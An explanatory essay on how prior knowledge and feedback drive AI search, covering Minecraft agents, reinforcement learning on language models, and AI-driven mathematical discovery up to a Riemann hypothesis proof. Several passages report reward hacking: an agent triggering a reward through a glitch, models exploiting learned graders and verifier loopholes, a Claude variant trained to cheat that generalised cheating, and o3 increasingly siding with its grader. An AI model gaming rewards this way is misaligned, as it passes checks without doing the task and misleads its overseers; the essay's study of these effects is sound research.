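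Each DreamerV3 training run lasted 100 million steps, which is about 58 days of play at 20 steps a second. All ten runs found at least one diamond, while three other learning algorithms found none in the same number of steps. At the end of training, DreamerV3 still obtained diamonds in only 0.4% of games, each up to 30 minutes long. A run took about nine days on one graphics processor, while VPT's imitation stage took about as long on 720.

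However, DreamerV3 played with easier controls. It could craft an item with a single command, whereas VPT's agent had to drag materials around a menu with the mouse. Hafner and colleagues also made blocks easier to break, because an agent that acts partly at random has trouble holding down a key. This removed the obstacle that makes getting the first log so unlikely. VPT's failure from scratch and DreamerV3's success therefore came on different versions of the task, so their diamond rates are not comparable.

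### Milestones as clicks

In each game, DreamerV3 also received a reward of +1 the first time it obtained each of twelve items, from a log through three pickaxes to the diamond. Like the clicks of Simon's defective safe, these rewards let the agent detect that it has part of the solution. Suppose an agent that has mastered one item has a 1% chance per game of stumbling on the next. With a reward for each item, it needs about 1,200 games to master all twelve. If it learned nothing until it reached the diamond, it would need about 10^24 games.

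DreamerV3 also needs the milestone rewards because it discounts later rewards by a factor of 0.997 per step. At the start of a game, a diamond 24,000 steps away is worth 0.997^24,000, or about 5 × 10^−32, of its full reward. That is far too little to affect what the agent does with its first tree, so the early milestones have to guide it instead.

*ARM-FM* (Creus Castanver, Mohamed and colleagues, 2025) tested the effect of rewarding subgoals in a game modelled on Minecraft. A standard learning algorithm made minimal progress when it was rewarded only for getting the diamond. The language model GPT-4o then wrote a list of subgoals, with code to detect when the agent reached each one. With rewards for these subgoals, the algorithm consistently completed the whole sequence. The agent rewarded for subgoals also received a description of its current subgoal, so the rewards may not account for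 the whole difference.

Milestones can also mislead an agent into local optima of the kind that trap hill climbers. For example, the fastest way to get stone is to dig straight down after making a wooden pickaxe, but an agent that does this leaves behind the crafting table it needs for a stone pickaxe. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) describes how VPT's agent found a glitch that quickly triggered the reward for a crafting table without producing a usable one, which prevented the agent from making more advanced items.

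DreamerV3's success is therefore consistent with step 2 of the argument, that a solver must exploit structure. Its world model learned regularities of the game, and the milestones supplied an ordered recipe for getting a diamond. People wrote that recipe, so DreamerV3 relied on human knowledge even though it learned without examples of human play. Milestones help only if the agent can reach the first one. VPT's agent had similar rewards when it learned from scratch, but almost never earned any.

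### Learning only from recordings

Unlike DreamerV3, Dreamer 4 learns from recordings of human play and never practises in the game itself. Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025), in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, trained it on 2,541 hours of recordings by VPT's paid players. The system first learned to predict the video and then to imitate the players. Finally, it practised inside its own predictions, with rewards for tasks shown in the recordings. The predictions were good enough that a human tester playing inside them completed 14 of 16 tasks, such as building a wall or rowing a boat.

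Dreamer 4 played 1,000 one-hour test games with an ordinary mouse and keyboard, without having practised in the game. It made a stone pickaxe in over 90% of them, made an iron pickaxe in 29%, and obtained diamonds in 0.7%. VPT's imitation-trained model, which had not practised in the game either, rarely progressed past making sticks, although it had trained on about 100 times as much video.

Hafner and colleagues also tried starting from broader knowledge. They trained Gemma 3, a general model that had already learned from text and images, to imitate the same recordings. It made an iron pickaxe in 11% of games. It did better than an imitator trained from scratch, but worse than one that had first learned to predict Minecraft video.

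Some of what Dreamer 4 learned about actions in one part of Minecraft carried over to others. In one experiment, the training data included players' actions for the game's ordinary world but only video for its two other dimensions, which look very different. The model's predictions of what actions would do in those dimensions still improved 76% to 80% as much as they did when it was trained with all the actions.

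### General-purpose models in Minecraft

In Scientific American (2025), Jeff Clune, one of VPT's developers, named killing the Ender Dragon, the game's most fearsome monster, as an even bigger target than the diamond. *A team of Gemini 4 Argon agents beats Minecraft* (Faldor, Singh and Raileanu, 2026) reports that four AI agents did so in 2026. Each was a copy of the same general-purpose coding agent, running on Google's Gemini 4 Argon model. Their instructions about the game were one paragraph long and contained no strategy. The agents had diamonds within two hours and killed the dragon after 27, having written 2,783 short programs to control their characters.

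Gemini 4 Argon already knew a lot about Minecraft from its training data, so the experiment does not show how it would do in an unfamiliar game. The agents still needed plenty of trial and error. They died 605 times and took about 21 hours to work out that crystals were healing the dragon. The experiment was a single run on Easy difficulty, and the agents used a software library that reported every nearby block, including ore behind solid rock.

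That last advantage can make a large difference. *EviCraft* (Yi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gave language models one hour of game time in two conditions. In one, the software tools that carried out the models' commands could use only what the character had seen or touched. In the other, they could also use information about hidden blocks nearby. Three mid-sized models obtained diamonds in 32% to 40% of games without the hidden information and 76% to 94% with it. The strongest model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, obtained them in 72% of games without it. The models' knowledge of the game included the steps for obtaining a diamond but not the location of the ore in a newly generated world, so they still had to search for it.

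### A game without familiar objects

People bring prior knowledge even to a game they have never played. To measure how much this helps, Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues (2018), in *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games*, designed a simple game with platforms, ladders, spikes and enemies. The player has to fetch a key and take it to a door, but the instructions did not reveal this. Dubey and colleagues then changed the game's appearance without changing its layout or goal. A separate group of 120 people played each of these versions:

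| Version of the game | Average time (minutes) | Average deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.8 | 3.3 |
| Plain coloured blocks replace the objects | 4.3 | 11.1 |
| Textures hide which surfaces can support the player | 4.7 | 10.7 |
| Misleading pictures, such as coins for enemies | 6.1 | 13.7 |
| Platforms and ladders all look different | 7.6 | 14.8 |
| Decoy blocks hide where the objects are | 7.7 | 20.2 |
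| All these kinds of visual knowledge removed | 20 | 40 |

Removing all this visual knowledge made people about eleven times slower. The true effect is probably larger, because many players gave up on the hardest version. Those who finished moved almost at random, and many said that they could solve it only by memorising it.

The most general knowledge, which infants acquire first, mattered most. People lost more time when they could not tell where the objects were, or could not assume that similar things behave alike, than when they could not recognise a key or a spike.

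The full game was too hard for reinforcement learning, so Dubey and colleagues compared people with a learning agent on a smaller game. People finished it with about 3,000 key presses, or 6,500 when its objects had unfamiliar textures. The agent took about four million for either version. In further tests, the agent slowed down only when things that behaved alike no longer looked alike, and then it needed nearly twice as many actions. They think this is because its network is built on the assumption that similar images mean similar things. So even an agent that learns from scratch can have some prior knowledge.

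Prior knowledge can also hurt performance. In another game, people assumed that the goal was to reach a princess, so they went straight to her and missed rewards hidden elsewhere. An agent that moved at random collected almost four times as much reward as they did.

### What prior knowledge bought

| System | Source of prior knowledge | Practice in the game | Controls | Games with a diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
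| VPT's reinforcement learning from scratch | None | Up to 27 years | Mouse and keyboard | None |
| VPT | 70,000 hours of video | 27 years | Mouse and keyboard | Almost 20% in 10 minutes |
| DreamerV3 | None | 58 days | Simplified | 0.4% in up to 30 minutes |
| Dreamer 4 | 2,541 hours of recordings | None | Mouse and keyboard | 0.7% in 60 minutes |
| Four language models in EviCraft, without hidden blocks | General training data | None | Ready-made tools | 32% to 72% in 60 minutes |

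Only the first two rows compare agents with and without prior knowledge under the same controls and rewards. The agent with prior knowledge found diamonds about as often as people do, while the one without it could not reliably collect wood. Dreamer 4 learned from recordings instead of practicing in the game. DreamerV3 needed no recordings of human play, but its easier controls put the first milestones within reach.

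These results support a modified version of step 3, in which an agent can need outside knowledge even when it has plenty of trials, if too few of them give feedback. When VPT's agent learned from scratch, it had an enormous number of trials, but they were of little use because almost all of them gave the same result.

The Minecraft results offer less support for step 4, because most of the knowledge that VPT and Dreamer 4 used came from Minecraft itself. An agent that has mastered Minecraft in this way cannot play Go or design a bridge. *General Intelligence Requires Rethinking Exploration* (Jiang, Rocktäschel and Grefenstette, 2022) argues that a fixed simulator, however varied, can only offer experience of the limited domain it was built to simulate. DreamerV3's algorithm worked on more than 150 tasks with the same settings, but, as with AlphaZero, only the learning method was general.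 Learning a single world model for many domains was left to future work.

The language models are better evidence for a general capability, since the same model can write business software and play Minecraft. But they were also trained on text about the game, so their success came from both specific knowledge and general skills such as programming and planning. Dubey and colleagues' experiment separates general from specific knowledge more clearly, and the general knowledge proved more valuable. However, the experiment mostly measured knowledge of how objects look and behave, which helps in many games but is not a general ability to learn.

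## Reinforcement learning on language models: trial and error from a strong starting point

VPT's agent learned from its own trials only after it had imitated people, and developers train language models in the same order. In pretraining, a neural network learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in trillions of tokens of text. Then, in reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the model practises on tasks with a verifier, such as maths questions with known answers or programs that have to pass tests.

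### Sample, score, reinforce

The Chinese company DeepSeek trains its reasoning models with a method called group relative policy optimisation. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, describe one round of it:

1. The model writes 16 answers to the same question. The answers differ because the model picks each token at random, according to the probabilities it has learned.
2. A verifier scores each answer, in the simplest case with 1 if the final result is correct and 0 if it isn't.
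3. The training program subtracts the group's average score from each answer's score and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. This gives the answer's advantage.
4. The program adjusts the model's parameters to make the tokens of answers with a positive advantage more likely, and those of answers with a negative advantage less likely. It limits the size of each update and penalises the model for moving too far from an earlier version of itself.

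If four of the 16 answers are correct, each correct one has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If only one is correct, its advantage is 3.87, so a rare success has a large effect. But if all 16 are wrong, every score equals the average, so all the advantages are zero and the model learns nothing from the question.

The advantage applies to the whole answer, so if a correct answer includes a mistake that the model later fixed, training reinforces the mistake too. The useful tokens can be identified only over many answers. Dwarkesh Podcast's *Eric Jang*, an interview with a robotics researcher who rebuilt AlphaGo, contrasts a language model, which may write more than 100,000 tokens for a single score, with AlphaGo, whose tree search suggests a better choice at every move.

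### What pretraining contributes

Suppose a model has a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, and a question has one correct answer that is 100 tokens long. A program that picks tokens at random would need, on average, 100,000^100, or 10^500, tries to produce this answer. A pretrained model that gets the question right 1% of the time would need about 100.

In Yudkowsky's measure of optimisation, hitting one answer in 10^500 takes 1,661 bits, and the pretrained model has all but 6.6 of them before its first trial. The real gap between the model and random typing is smaller, because a correct answer can be worded in many ways. But even with 10^100 acceptable wordings, random typing would need 10^400 tries. The number of bits doesn't measure difficulty, however, because a model that writes fluent nonsense about the right subject already has most of them, and the last few may be the hardest to get.

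Reinforcement learning needs this head start because it only strengthens what the model already does at least occasionally. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) tests this with the Price equation, which biologists use to calculate how natural selection changes the average level of a trait. In training, it predicts that a trait becomes more common when answers that have it earn more reward than answers that lack it. In a small constructed example, the predictions matched the actual changes very closely. A trait associated with high reward could not increase or decrease if none of the possible answers had it.

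DeepSeek's base model had learned from 14.8 trillion tokens of web pages and e-books. Guo and colleagues credit the large amount of maths and code in this text for the model's ability to produce plausible solutions, from which reinforcement learning could select the good ones. Some of the web pages also contained answers generated by OpenAI's models. So, as in Minecraft, much of the prior knowledge came from material very close to the task.

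### The information in a pass or a fail

If a model succeeds with probability p, a pass/fail score carries on average

H(p) = −p log2 p − (1 − p) log2(1 − p)

bits of information. The maximum is one bit, at a success rate of 50%. The last column of the table gives the share of 16-answer groups that contain both a success and a failure, since the model learns only from those.

| Success rate | Information per answer | Groups the model can learn from |
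|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 bit | over 99.99% |
| 10% | 0.47 bits | 81% |
| 1% | 0.08 bits | 15% |
| 0.1% | 0.01 bits | 1.6% |
| One in a million | 0.00002 bits | 0.0016% |

At a success rate of one in a million, a success would carry 20 bits, but the model would have to write about a million answers to get it, and each failure would provide almost no information. The burglar at Simon's silent safe has the same problem. The table is also symmetrical, so a model that succeeds 99% of the time learns as little per answer as one that succeeds 1% of the time. Developers therefore get the most from questions of medium difficulty. Which questions qualify depends on what the model already knows.

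### DeepSeek-R1-Zero

Guo and colleagues created DeepSeek-R1-Zero by training a base model only with reinforcement learning, using one reward for a correct result and another for separating the reasoning from the answer. They gave it no examples of human reasoning written for training, because they suspected that such examples would limit what it tried.

Training lasted 10,400 steps. In each step the model wrote 16 answers to each of 32 questions, for a total of 5.3 million answers. Its accuracy on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a contest for strong high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. When the model answered each question several times and its most common answer was taken as final, accuracy reached 86.7%, far above the average human contestant's.

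The model's answers also grew much longer, although no reward depended on length. The model increasingly checked its work and tried alternative approaches, and at one point in training it suddenly began using the word "wait" much more often when it went back over a step.

Guo and colleagues left out mathematical proofs because they were hard to check automatically. They also did not use a second neural network to score the reasoning, because they had found that models learn to exploit its weaknesses. They did little reinforcement learning on software engineering tasks because the tests took so long to run, and the finished DeepSeek-R1 was not much better at these tasks than its predecessor. All these limits come from the verifier rather than the size of the search space, and the last is the problem of slow trials that step 3 describes.

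### Ord's argument about inefficiency

Toby Ord, a philosopher at the University of Oxford, thinks a serious weakness of this way of training is how little a model can learn from each token it processes. In *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025), he compares it with pretraining, where the next token carries up to 16 bits at first, and about three bits once the model can predict most of the text. In reinforcement learning, the model may write 10,000 tokens of reasoning and receive at most one bit, or 0.0001 bits per token. For long software tasks that take a million tokens, it receives at most a millionth of a bit per token. Ord concludes that the shift to reinforcement learning has reduced the information available for a given amount of computation by a factor of 1,000 to 1,000,000.

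The arithmetic is right, and the information per answer can be even less than it assumes, since the table above shows that one bit is the maximum. DeepSeek-R1-Zero's 5.3 million answers provided at most 5.3 million bits about correctness, or two-thirds of a megabyte. At three bits a token, the base model's pretraining text contained about 44 trillion bits, roughly eight million times as much. Training on those answers still raised accuracy on the maths contest fivefold.

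The most likely explanation is that the model didn't need many bits. If it already solves a question 1% of the time, it is 6.6 bits away from solving it every time, and a habit such as checking its work can help with thousands of questions. Ord warns that his figures are only upper limits on what a model can learn, and that a bit about success at the task may be far more useful than a bit about the exact wording of a careless online comment. Developers can also score partial success. For example, a program that has to pass ten tests can get eleven scores, which carry up to 3.5 bits.

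So Ord's argument is strongest for long tasks that are far from what the model can already do. If a month-long project ends in a single pass or fail, the model gets at most one bit of information from it, and much less if it nearly always fails. For such tasks, step 3 holds even when a perfect verifier exists.

Ord later argued that returns to this training are poor in practice too. *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* uses OpenAI's published results to estimate that reinforcement learning needs 10,000 times as much computation to match the gain from letting a model do 100 times as much computation when it answers. In the online version, *How well does RL scale*, Ord guessed that an improvement as large as that from GPT-3 to GPT-4 would take about a million times as much reinforcement learning. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) replies that the data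 on this are limited, and that the cost of reaching any given level of capability falls fast.

In December 2026, Anthropic's chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, published figures suggesting that the gains have still been large. According to IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, he compared models on pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text, and on an index of general capability.

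| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

OpenAI used large-scale reinforcement learning to train o1 and o3 to reason. Both models are much more capable than GPT-4o, though they predict text hardly any better. They also surpass GPT-4.5, which predicts text better than all three. Part of the gain comes from the long reasoning they write before answering, which takes more computation per question.

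### New abilities or more reliable ones

If reinforcement learning only strengthens what a model already does, it might add no abilities at all. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tested this with a measure called pass@k. They sampled k answers to each question and counted the question as solved if at least one was correct. A model with success rate p solves a question within k tries with probability

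1 − (1 − p)^k

so pass@1 is its ordinary accuracy, and pass@k for a large k shows which questions it can solve at all.

Training can raise a model's pass@1 while lowering its score over many tries. Suppose a test has two questions and the base model solves each of them 10% of the time. After training, the model solves the first 90% of the time and never solves the second. Its pass@1 has risen from 10% to 45%. With seven tries, however, the base model scores 52% and the trained model 50%. With 64 tries, the base model scores 99.9% and the trained model still scores 50%.

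Yue and colleagues found this crossing on every maths test they used. They compared base models of 7 to 32 billion parameters with versions that others had trained by reinforcement learning. The trained versions were ahead on the first try, in one case by nearly 30 percentage points, but the base models caught up after tens or hundreds of tries and then overtook them. On the Minerva test, the 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more of the problems within 128 tries.

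A model can reach the right answer through a wrong argument, so Yue and colleagues also read the reasoning behind the rarest successes. They checked the hardest questions that the models could solve in a set of school maths problems. The base model produced at least one valid argument for 24 of 25, and the trained model for 23 of 25. They concluded that current reinforcement learning makes models find correct answers more often but adds no fundamentally new reasoning, and that it narrows the range of problems a model can solve. Training on a stronger model's answers did widen that range.

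In 2025 researchers at NVIDIA reached the opposite conclusion with ProRL, after training a small model for longer and on less familiar kinds of reasoning task. They found many tasks that the base model failed however often they sampled it, and that the trained model solved every time. Sampling can't prove that a success rate is zero, since a model that succeeds 1% of the time will fail 256 times in a row about one time in 13. But going from 1% or less to 100% is still a large improvement, and on those tasks the curves don't cross.

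The two findings are compatible. Yue and colleagues mostly tested the kinds of maths and programming problem that pretraining text covers well, so the base models had less left to learn. They also limited their conclusion to the training methods of the time, and suggested that larger-scale training and tasks with many rounds of feedback might do better. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that ordering the training can take a model beyond the abilities of its base model. This would not contradict the Price equation, because a model that never solves a hard problem can practise on easier ones until it occasionally solves the hard one, and training can then reinforce those successes. Feng and colleagues' Sokoban program solved its hardest puzzles in a similar way.

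Long tasks give another reason not to make too much of the distinction. Imagine a task with 20 steps that all have to be right. If a model gets each step right 1% of the time, it completes the task once in 10^40 tries, which is practically no better than brute force. If training raises the rate to 80% per step, it succeeds about once in 87 tries. The training has made the whole task feasible, but pass@k on single steps would show almost no gain when k is several hundred, because the base model could already get each step right within that many tries. Reasoning models have since proved theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades, which would be hard to explain if they could only repeat arguments their base models were already able to produce in full.

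The changes to the network are nonetheless surprisingly simple. In *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models*, Cai, Cao and colleagues (2026) looked at how reinforcement learning changes a model's large tables of parameters. They kept only the strongest pattern in each table of changes and recovered over 99% of the improvement in reasoning. For a table of 4,096 by 4,096 parameters, such a pattern takes about 8,200 numbers to describe instead of 16.8 million. This fits the small amount of information in the scores and suggests that reinforcement learning mainly adjusts how the model uses what it learned from text.

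### Does varied training favour general strategies?

Step 4 holds that a general core capability carries knowledge between tasks. A language model's knowledge comes mostly from pretraining, but reinforcement learning influences which parts of it the model uses. If developers train one model on many kinds of task at once, will it learn a separate trick for each or a few strategies that work for all of them? This matters in practice because current training is quite varied. NVIDIA's *Mastering Agentic Techniques* reports that Nemotron 3 Super trained on tasks from 37 datasets with 21 verifiers, making about 1.2 million attempts.

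Teun van der Weij and colleagues from Apollo Research, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research propose a framework called Trait Selection Decomposition in Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026). It breaks down changes in how often a model shows a trait into the training pressures that cause them. One prediction is that, for a fixed amount of computation, more varied training favours strategies that work across environments, such as seeking reward.

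A simplified example shows why this could happen. Suppose that each update in which a strategy earns reward doubles its weight relative to everything else the model might do. A local trick that works in only one environment starts with a weight of 0.01, and a general strategy that works equally well in every environment starts with 0.00001. Twenty updates in one environment double both weights 20 times, so the local trick remains 1,000 times as common. If the developer spreads the 20 updates evenly over ten environments, each local trick doubles only twice, to 0.04. The general strategy still doubles 20 times, to about 10, which makes it about 260 times as common as each local trick.

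The essay *Physics of RL* reaches a similar result with its own toy model. The rarer reward-seeking is at the start, the more varied the training has to be before it becomes dominant, but enough variety can make up for a very low starting probability. Redwood Research's *The behavioral selection model* likewise holds that the outcome depends on both how well a way of thinking is rewarded and how likely it was beforehand.

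This gives step 4 some support that doesn't depend on Wentworth's claim about compact solutions. Even if a network has room for a thousand separate tricks, a shared strategy is reinforced more often than any one of them. But the strategy must already be in the model's repertoire, and it must work at least nearly as well as the specialised tricks. In my example, a local trick that tripled its weight with every update would still lose to the shared strategy, but one that earned its reward much more often from the start might not.

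Working out what the grader rewards and supplying it is a general strategy that helps in every graded task, but it is closer to a motive than to an ability. A model that does this still has to know how to solve the problem. A commenter on *Physics of RL* pointed out that arithmetic also carries over to many environments. Varied training could therefore produce a collection of widely useful skills rather than a single core capability.

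Evidence on how far habits spread is mixed. OpenAI added a small amount of training in traits such as honesty and openness to correction to a model's ordinary reinforcement learning. The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers show small doses of "beneficial trait" training make AI models* reports improvements on 44 of 53 tests, and training on health conversations alone also improved results in other fields. The limits were clearer when Anthropic researchers deliberately trained a version of Claude on tasks that rewarded cheating, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization*. The model also cheated on other graded tasks, but behaved normally elsewhere unless it was told that a grader was watching.

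On reward-seeking, Apollo Research and OpenAI reported in July 2026 that later versions of o3 sided with their grader more than earlier ones did. vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, repeated the test on Olmo 3, an openly documented model, and did not find the effect.

Abilities may carry over to new areas less readily than habits. Ord suspects that reinforcement learning produces great depth in the areas developers choose and little improvement elsewhere, whereas pretraining covered every subject people write about. Results from DeepSeek-R1 fit this. A training stage devoted to reasoning raised its accuracy on the maths contest from 59% to 74%. On two tests of how well the model handles general requests, one score rose from 50.1 to 55.8 and the other fell from 77.0 to 73.2. Both improved greatly only in later stages, when DeepSeek also trained the model on general requests.

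## Mathematics: from guided program search to the Riemann hypothesis

DeepSeek left proofs out of its reinforcement learning because they were hard to check automatically. AI models can now write proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every logical step, and in 2026 they solved hundreds of problems that mathematicians had failed to solve.

There is no limit to the number of possible proofs. A program could check whether each text of one character is a proof, then each text of two characters, and so on. If a theorem has a proof, the program will eventually find it. But with 100 different characters there are 10^36 texts of just 18 characters, and a machine that had checked 10^18 texts a second since the universe began would not have finished them.

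Checking a proof is exact and usually quick, but it gives little guidance, because a proof with one wrong step in a thousand fails just like one that is wrong throughout. Mathematicians can prove smaller results first, but they often can't tell in advance which ones will help.

In many problems, the goal is to find an object rather than a proof, such as the largest set of points with some property. One object can be better than another, so a verifier can score partial success. Language models made their first discoveries on problems of this kind.

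### FunSearch

The cap set problem concerns points whose coordinates are all 0, 1 or 2. Three different points form a line if their values in every coordinate add up to a multiple of three, as with (0,0), (0,1) and (0,2). A cap set is a set of points that contains no line, and the problem is to find the largest one. In two dimensions, the largest cap set has four of the nine points. Mathematicians know the exact maximum size only up to six dimensions.

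Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues (2023), in *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models*, put the search space in eight dimensions at about 3^1600, or 10^763. Checking a candidate is easy, however. For a set of 512 points, a computer goes through all 130,816 pairs and looks up whether the point that would complete each pair's line is also in the set.

Their system, FunSearch, looks for a short program that builds a good set. It works as follows:

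1. People write a skeleton, which is the fixed part of the program. It gives every point a priority, then goes through the points from the highest priority to the lowest and adds each one unless it would complete a line. Only the function that calculates the priorities can change. At first it gives every point the same priority.
2. FunSearch picks two earlier versions of this function, favouring short ones with high scores, and shows them to a language model in order of score. The model writes the next version.
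3. The verifier runs the new program and scores it by the size of the set it builds. FunSearch discards programs that crash or take too long.
4. FunSearch stores the program and repeats the process. It evolves several separate populations, and from time to time replaces the worst half of them with copies of good programs from the others. This helps it to escape local optima.

The skeleton rejects any point that would complete a line, so every priority function that runs produces a valid cap set and gets a score. The search therefore has a score to improve on from the first trial.

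FunSearch found a cap set of 512 points in eight dimensions after generating about a million programs. The previous record was 496 points. Only four of 140 runs reached 512.

### With and without the language model

Romera-Paredes and colleagues tested which parts of FunSearch mattered on a related problem, whose solutions show how to combine small cap sets into large ones. The best possible solution has 3,003 elements. The supplement to *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* gives these results for five runs of each version:

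| Version of the system | Runs that found the best solution |
|---|---|
| FunSearch with Codey, Google's language model for code | 2 |
| One earlier program in each prompt instead of two | 1 |
| One population instead of several | 0 |
| No evolution, only the original prompt | 0 |
| No skeleton | 0 |
| StarCoder, an openly available model, instead of Codey | 0 |
| Random changes to the code instead of a language model | 0 |

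A system that succeeds 40% of the time will fail five times in a row in 8% of cases, so having no successes in five runs proves little on its own. The sizes of the sets are more informative. StarCoder's sets were still large enough to improve on an earlier record, while removing the skeleton or the evolution reduced the sizes the most.

Random changes never came within 240 elements of the best solution, even after more than 50 million programs. FunSearch had needed about two million. Romera-Paredes and colleagues had adjusted the random changes by hand to make some of FunSearch's best programs reachable, but kept finding operations they had left out. Codey could already write such operations because it had been trained on code, although it had no extra training on these problems.

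This comparison isolates the effect of prior knowledge well, since the skeleton, the verifier and the evolutionary procedure were the same with and without the model. Knowledge of other people's programs helped more than running 25 times as many trials. But random changes did better than Romera-Paredes and colleagues had expected, and Codey did badly without evolution, so FunSearch needed both knowledge and feedback.

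Searching among short programs also favours regular solutions. For a smaller version of the problem, fewer than 1% of the best solutions have a certain symmetry, yet all three runs that found a best solution found a symmetric one. People noticed the symmetry when they read the programs. They then restricted the search to symmetric sets, which is how FunSearch found the set of 3,003 elements. A conventional solver, with 1,024 copies running for at least 50 hours each, solved only the smallest of five versions of the problem. It solved three when given extra constraints that mathematicians had worked out by hand.

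### AlphaEvolve

*AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025) introduces a successor from Google DeepMind that can rewrite whole files of code. The user supplies a starting program and a verifier. A language model receives a prompt containing earlier programs and their scores, then proposes edits. The verifier runs the edited program on easy cases first and moves on to harder ones only if the results are promising. AlphaEvolve then stores the program as a possible parent for later ones.

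FunSearch used millions of samples from a language model and did not benefit from larger models. AlphaEvolve needs only thousands of samples, so a single trial can take hours of computation, and its results improve with better language models.

One AlphaEvolve result concerns multiplying two 4 × 4 matrices (tables of numbers). The school method takes 64 multiplications. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a method that takes 49, and AlphaEvolve found one that takes 48 and also works for complex numbers. The saving grows for large matrices, because each of the 16 entries can itself be a matrix. The work for n × n matrices grows roughly as n^2.807 with Strassen's method and n^2.792 with the new one. AlphaEvolve improved a standard optimisation program through 15 changes, and the improved program found the method.

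*DeltaEvolve* (2026) tested what the model learns from in a system of this kind. Performance hardly changed when the model saw the best earlier programs without their scores, but it collapsed when the model saw scores with a random selection of earlier programs. The model seems to learn mainly from good examples, which the verifier has to pick out first. *CodeEvolve* (2025), which presents an open-source system of the same type, attributes the system's results to the combination of its parts rather than to any one of them.

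### Sixty-seven problems

In *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025), including the Fields medalist Terence Tao, tried AlphaEvolve on 67 problems from analysis, combinatorics, geometry and number theory. For most of the problems it matched the best known solution, and for several it found a better one. Preparing a problem usually took a few hours at most.

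AlphaEvolve mostly wrote programs that search for an object, instead of programs that build it directly. Each program had a fixed time, for example 100 seconds, to improve the best object found so far, and could try millions of candidates. One slow call to the language model could therefore produce a huge number of quick trials. The programs that did well early on made large changes to the object, while later ones specialised in fine adjustments.

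The benefit of a stronger model depended on the problem. On a simple problem, a cheap model needed about twice as many calls as a model that cost 15 to 30 times as much per token, so the cheap model cost less overall. It beat the published record for a few dollars. On a harder problem, the cheap model never found the most elaborate constructions.

Human knowledge also made a large difference. One problem asks for a small set of points in a q × q grid such that every point of the grid lies on a line whose other points are all in the set. Without hints, AlphaEvolve found sets that left out about q log q points. Georgiev and colleagues then told it that a set could leave out about q^(3/2) points, without explaining how, and it found such sets. For q = 10,201, this is roughly a million points instead of 94,000, ignoring constant factors. AlphaEvolve always did much better when an expert in the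 problem wrote the prompt.

The verifier also had to be designed carefully. In a problem about cylinders that must all touch each other, Georgiev and colleagues scored the distances between the cylinders rather than counting the pairs that touched. This rewarded near misses and led to faster progress. AlphaEvolve also exploited loopholes, for example when a verifier tested whether a function was positive by checking only certain points.

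Georgiev and colleagues concluded that AlphaEvolve excels at finding the right combination of standard ideas when the only obstacle is time and effort. They thought it was probably the wrong tool for problems that require a deep new insight. Within a year, general-purpose models were proving theorems that many mathematicians had thought required such an insight.

### Four thousand problems and mostly one prompt

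On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 manuscripts with solutions or progress on 372 problems, from algebra and geometry to probability and logic. *New Math from OpenAI* (thezvi, 2026) reports that a single unreleased model had attempted about 4,000 problems, mostly with one prompt each. The prompt was to produce a full solution even if the problem was listed as open. Like AlphaEvolve's hint, this instruction implied that success was possible but contained no mathematics.

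The release included a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which limits how well efficient algorithms can approximate the answers to many hard problems. It also included a proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, which is a large step towards the Riemann hypothesis and was one of the few results that took more than one prompt.

Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (2026) reports that only 127 of the 372 came with code that a computer can check. For most of the others, the model had to judge its own arguments before mathematicians read them, and it did this well. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts, none with Lean proofs, and thezvi argued that mathematicians keen to catch a mistake would have found many more if the checking had been poor. The published reasoning shows that the model spent much of its effort checking its arguments.

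### The Riemann hypothesis

Prime numbers become rarer along the number line, but their exact positions look random. In 1859 Bernhard Riemann connected them to the zeta function, a formula that takes complex numbers as inputs. He proposed that all the inputs that make it zero, apart from some well-understood ones, lie on a single line. If so, the primes are spread about as evenly as they can be. Mathematicians have proved many theorems that hold if he was right.

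In August 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude had failed to prove the Riemann hypothesis but had, in the attempt, produced a related result that built on earlier work by mathematicians. According to Scientific American's *No, Anthropic's AI didn't just solve math's hardest problem*, the hypothesis was no closer to a solution.

The proof came three months later from Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, working with Claude. Head Topics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* (2026) summarises the timeline in his four-page announcement. He began in earnest on 6 October, tried several approaches, and made the breakthrough on 15 November by combining methods. A day later he and Claude had proved the generalised Riemann hypothesis, which covers a wider family of functions, and he published the proof on 20 November.

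Alpöge chose the direction. In 1969 Sergei Stepanov had proved a similar statement in a simpler setting that resembles the whole numbers, using a technique from calculus that does not work for the whole numbers. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* explains that Alpöge found a substitute, a chain of mathematical transformations, and Claude worked out how long the chain had to be. IBTimes UK's *What Is the Riemann Hypothesis?* (2026) adds that Claude suggested a length equal to the square root of X, a quantity in the argument. Alpöge wrote that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line", and admitted that he was not yet an expert in the parts it had supplied.

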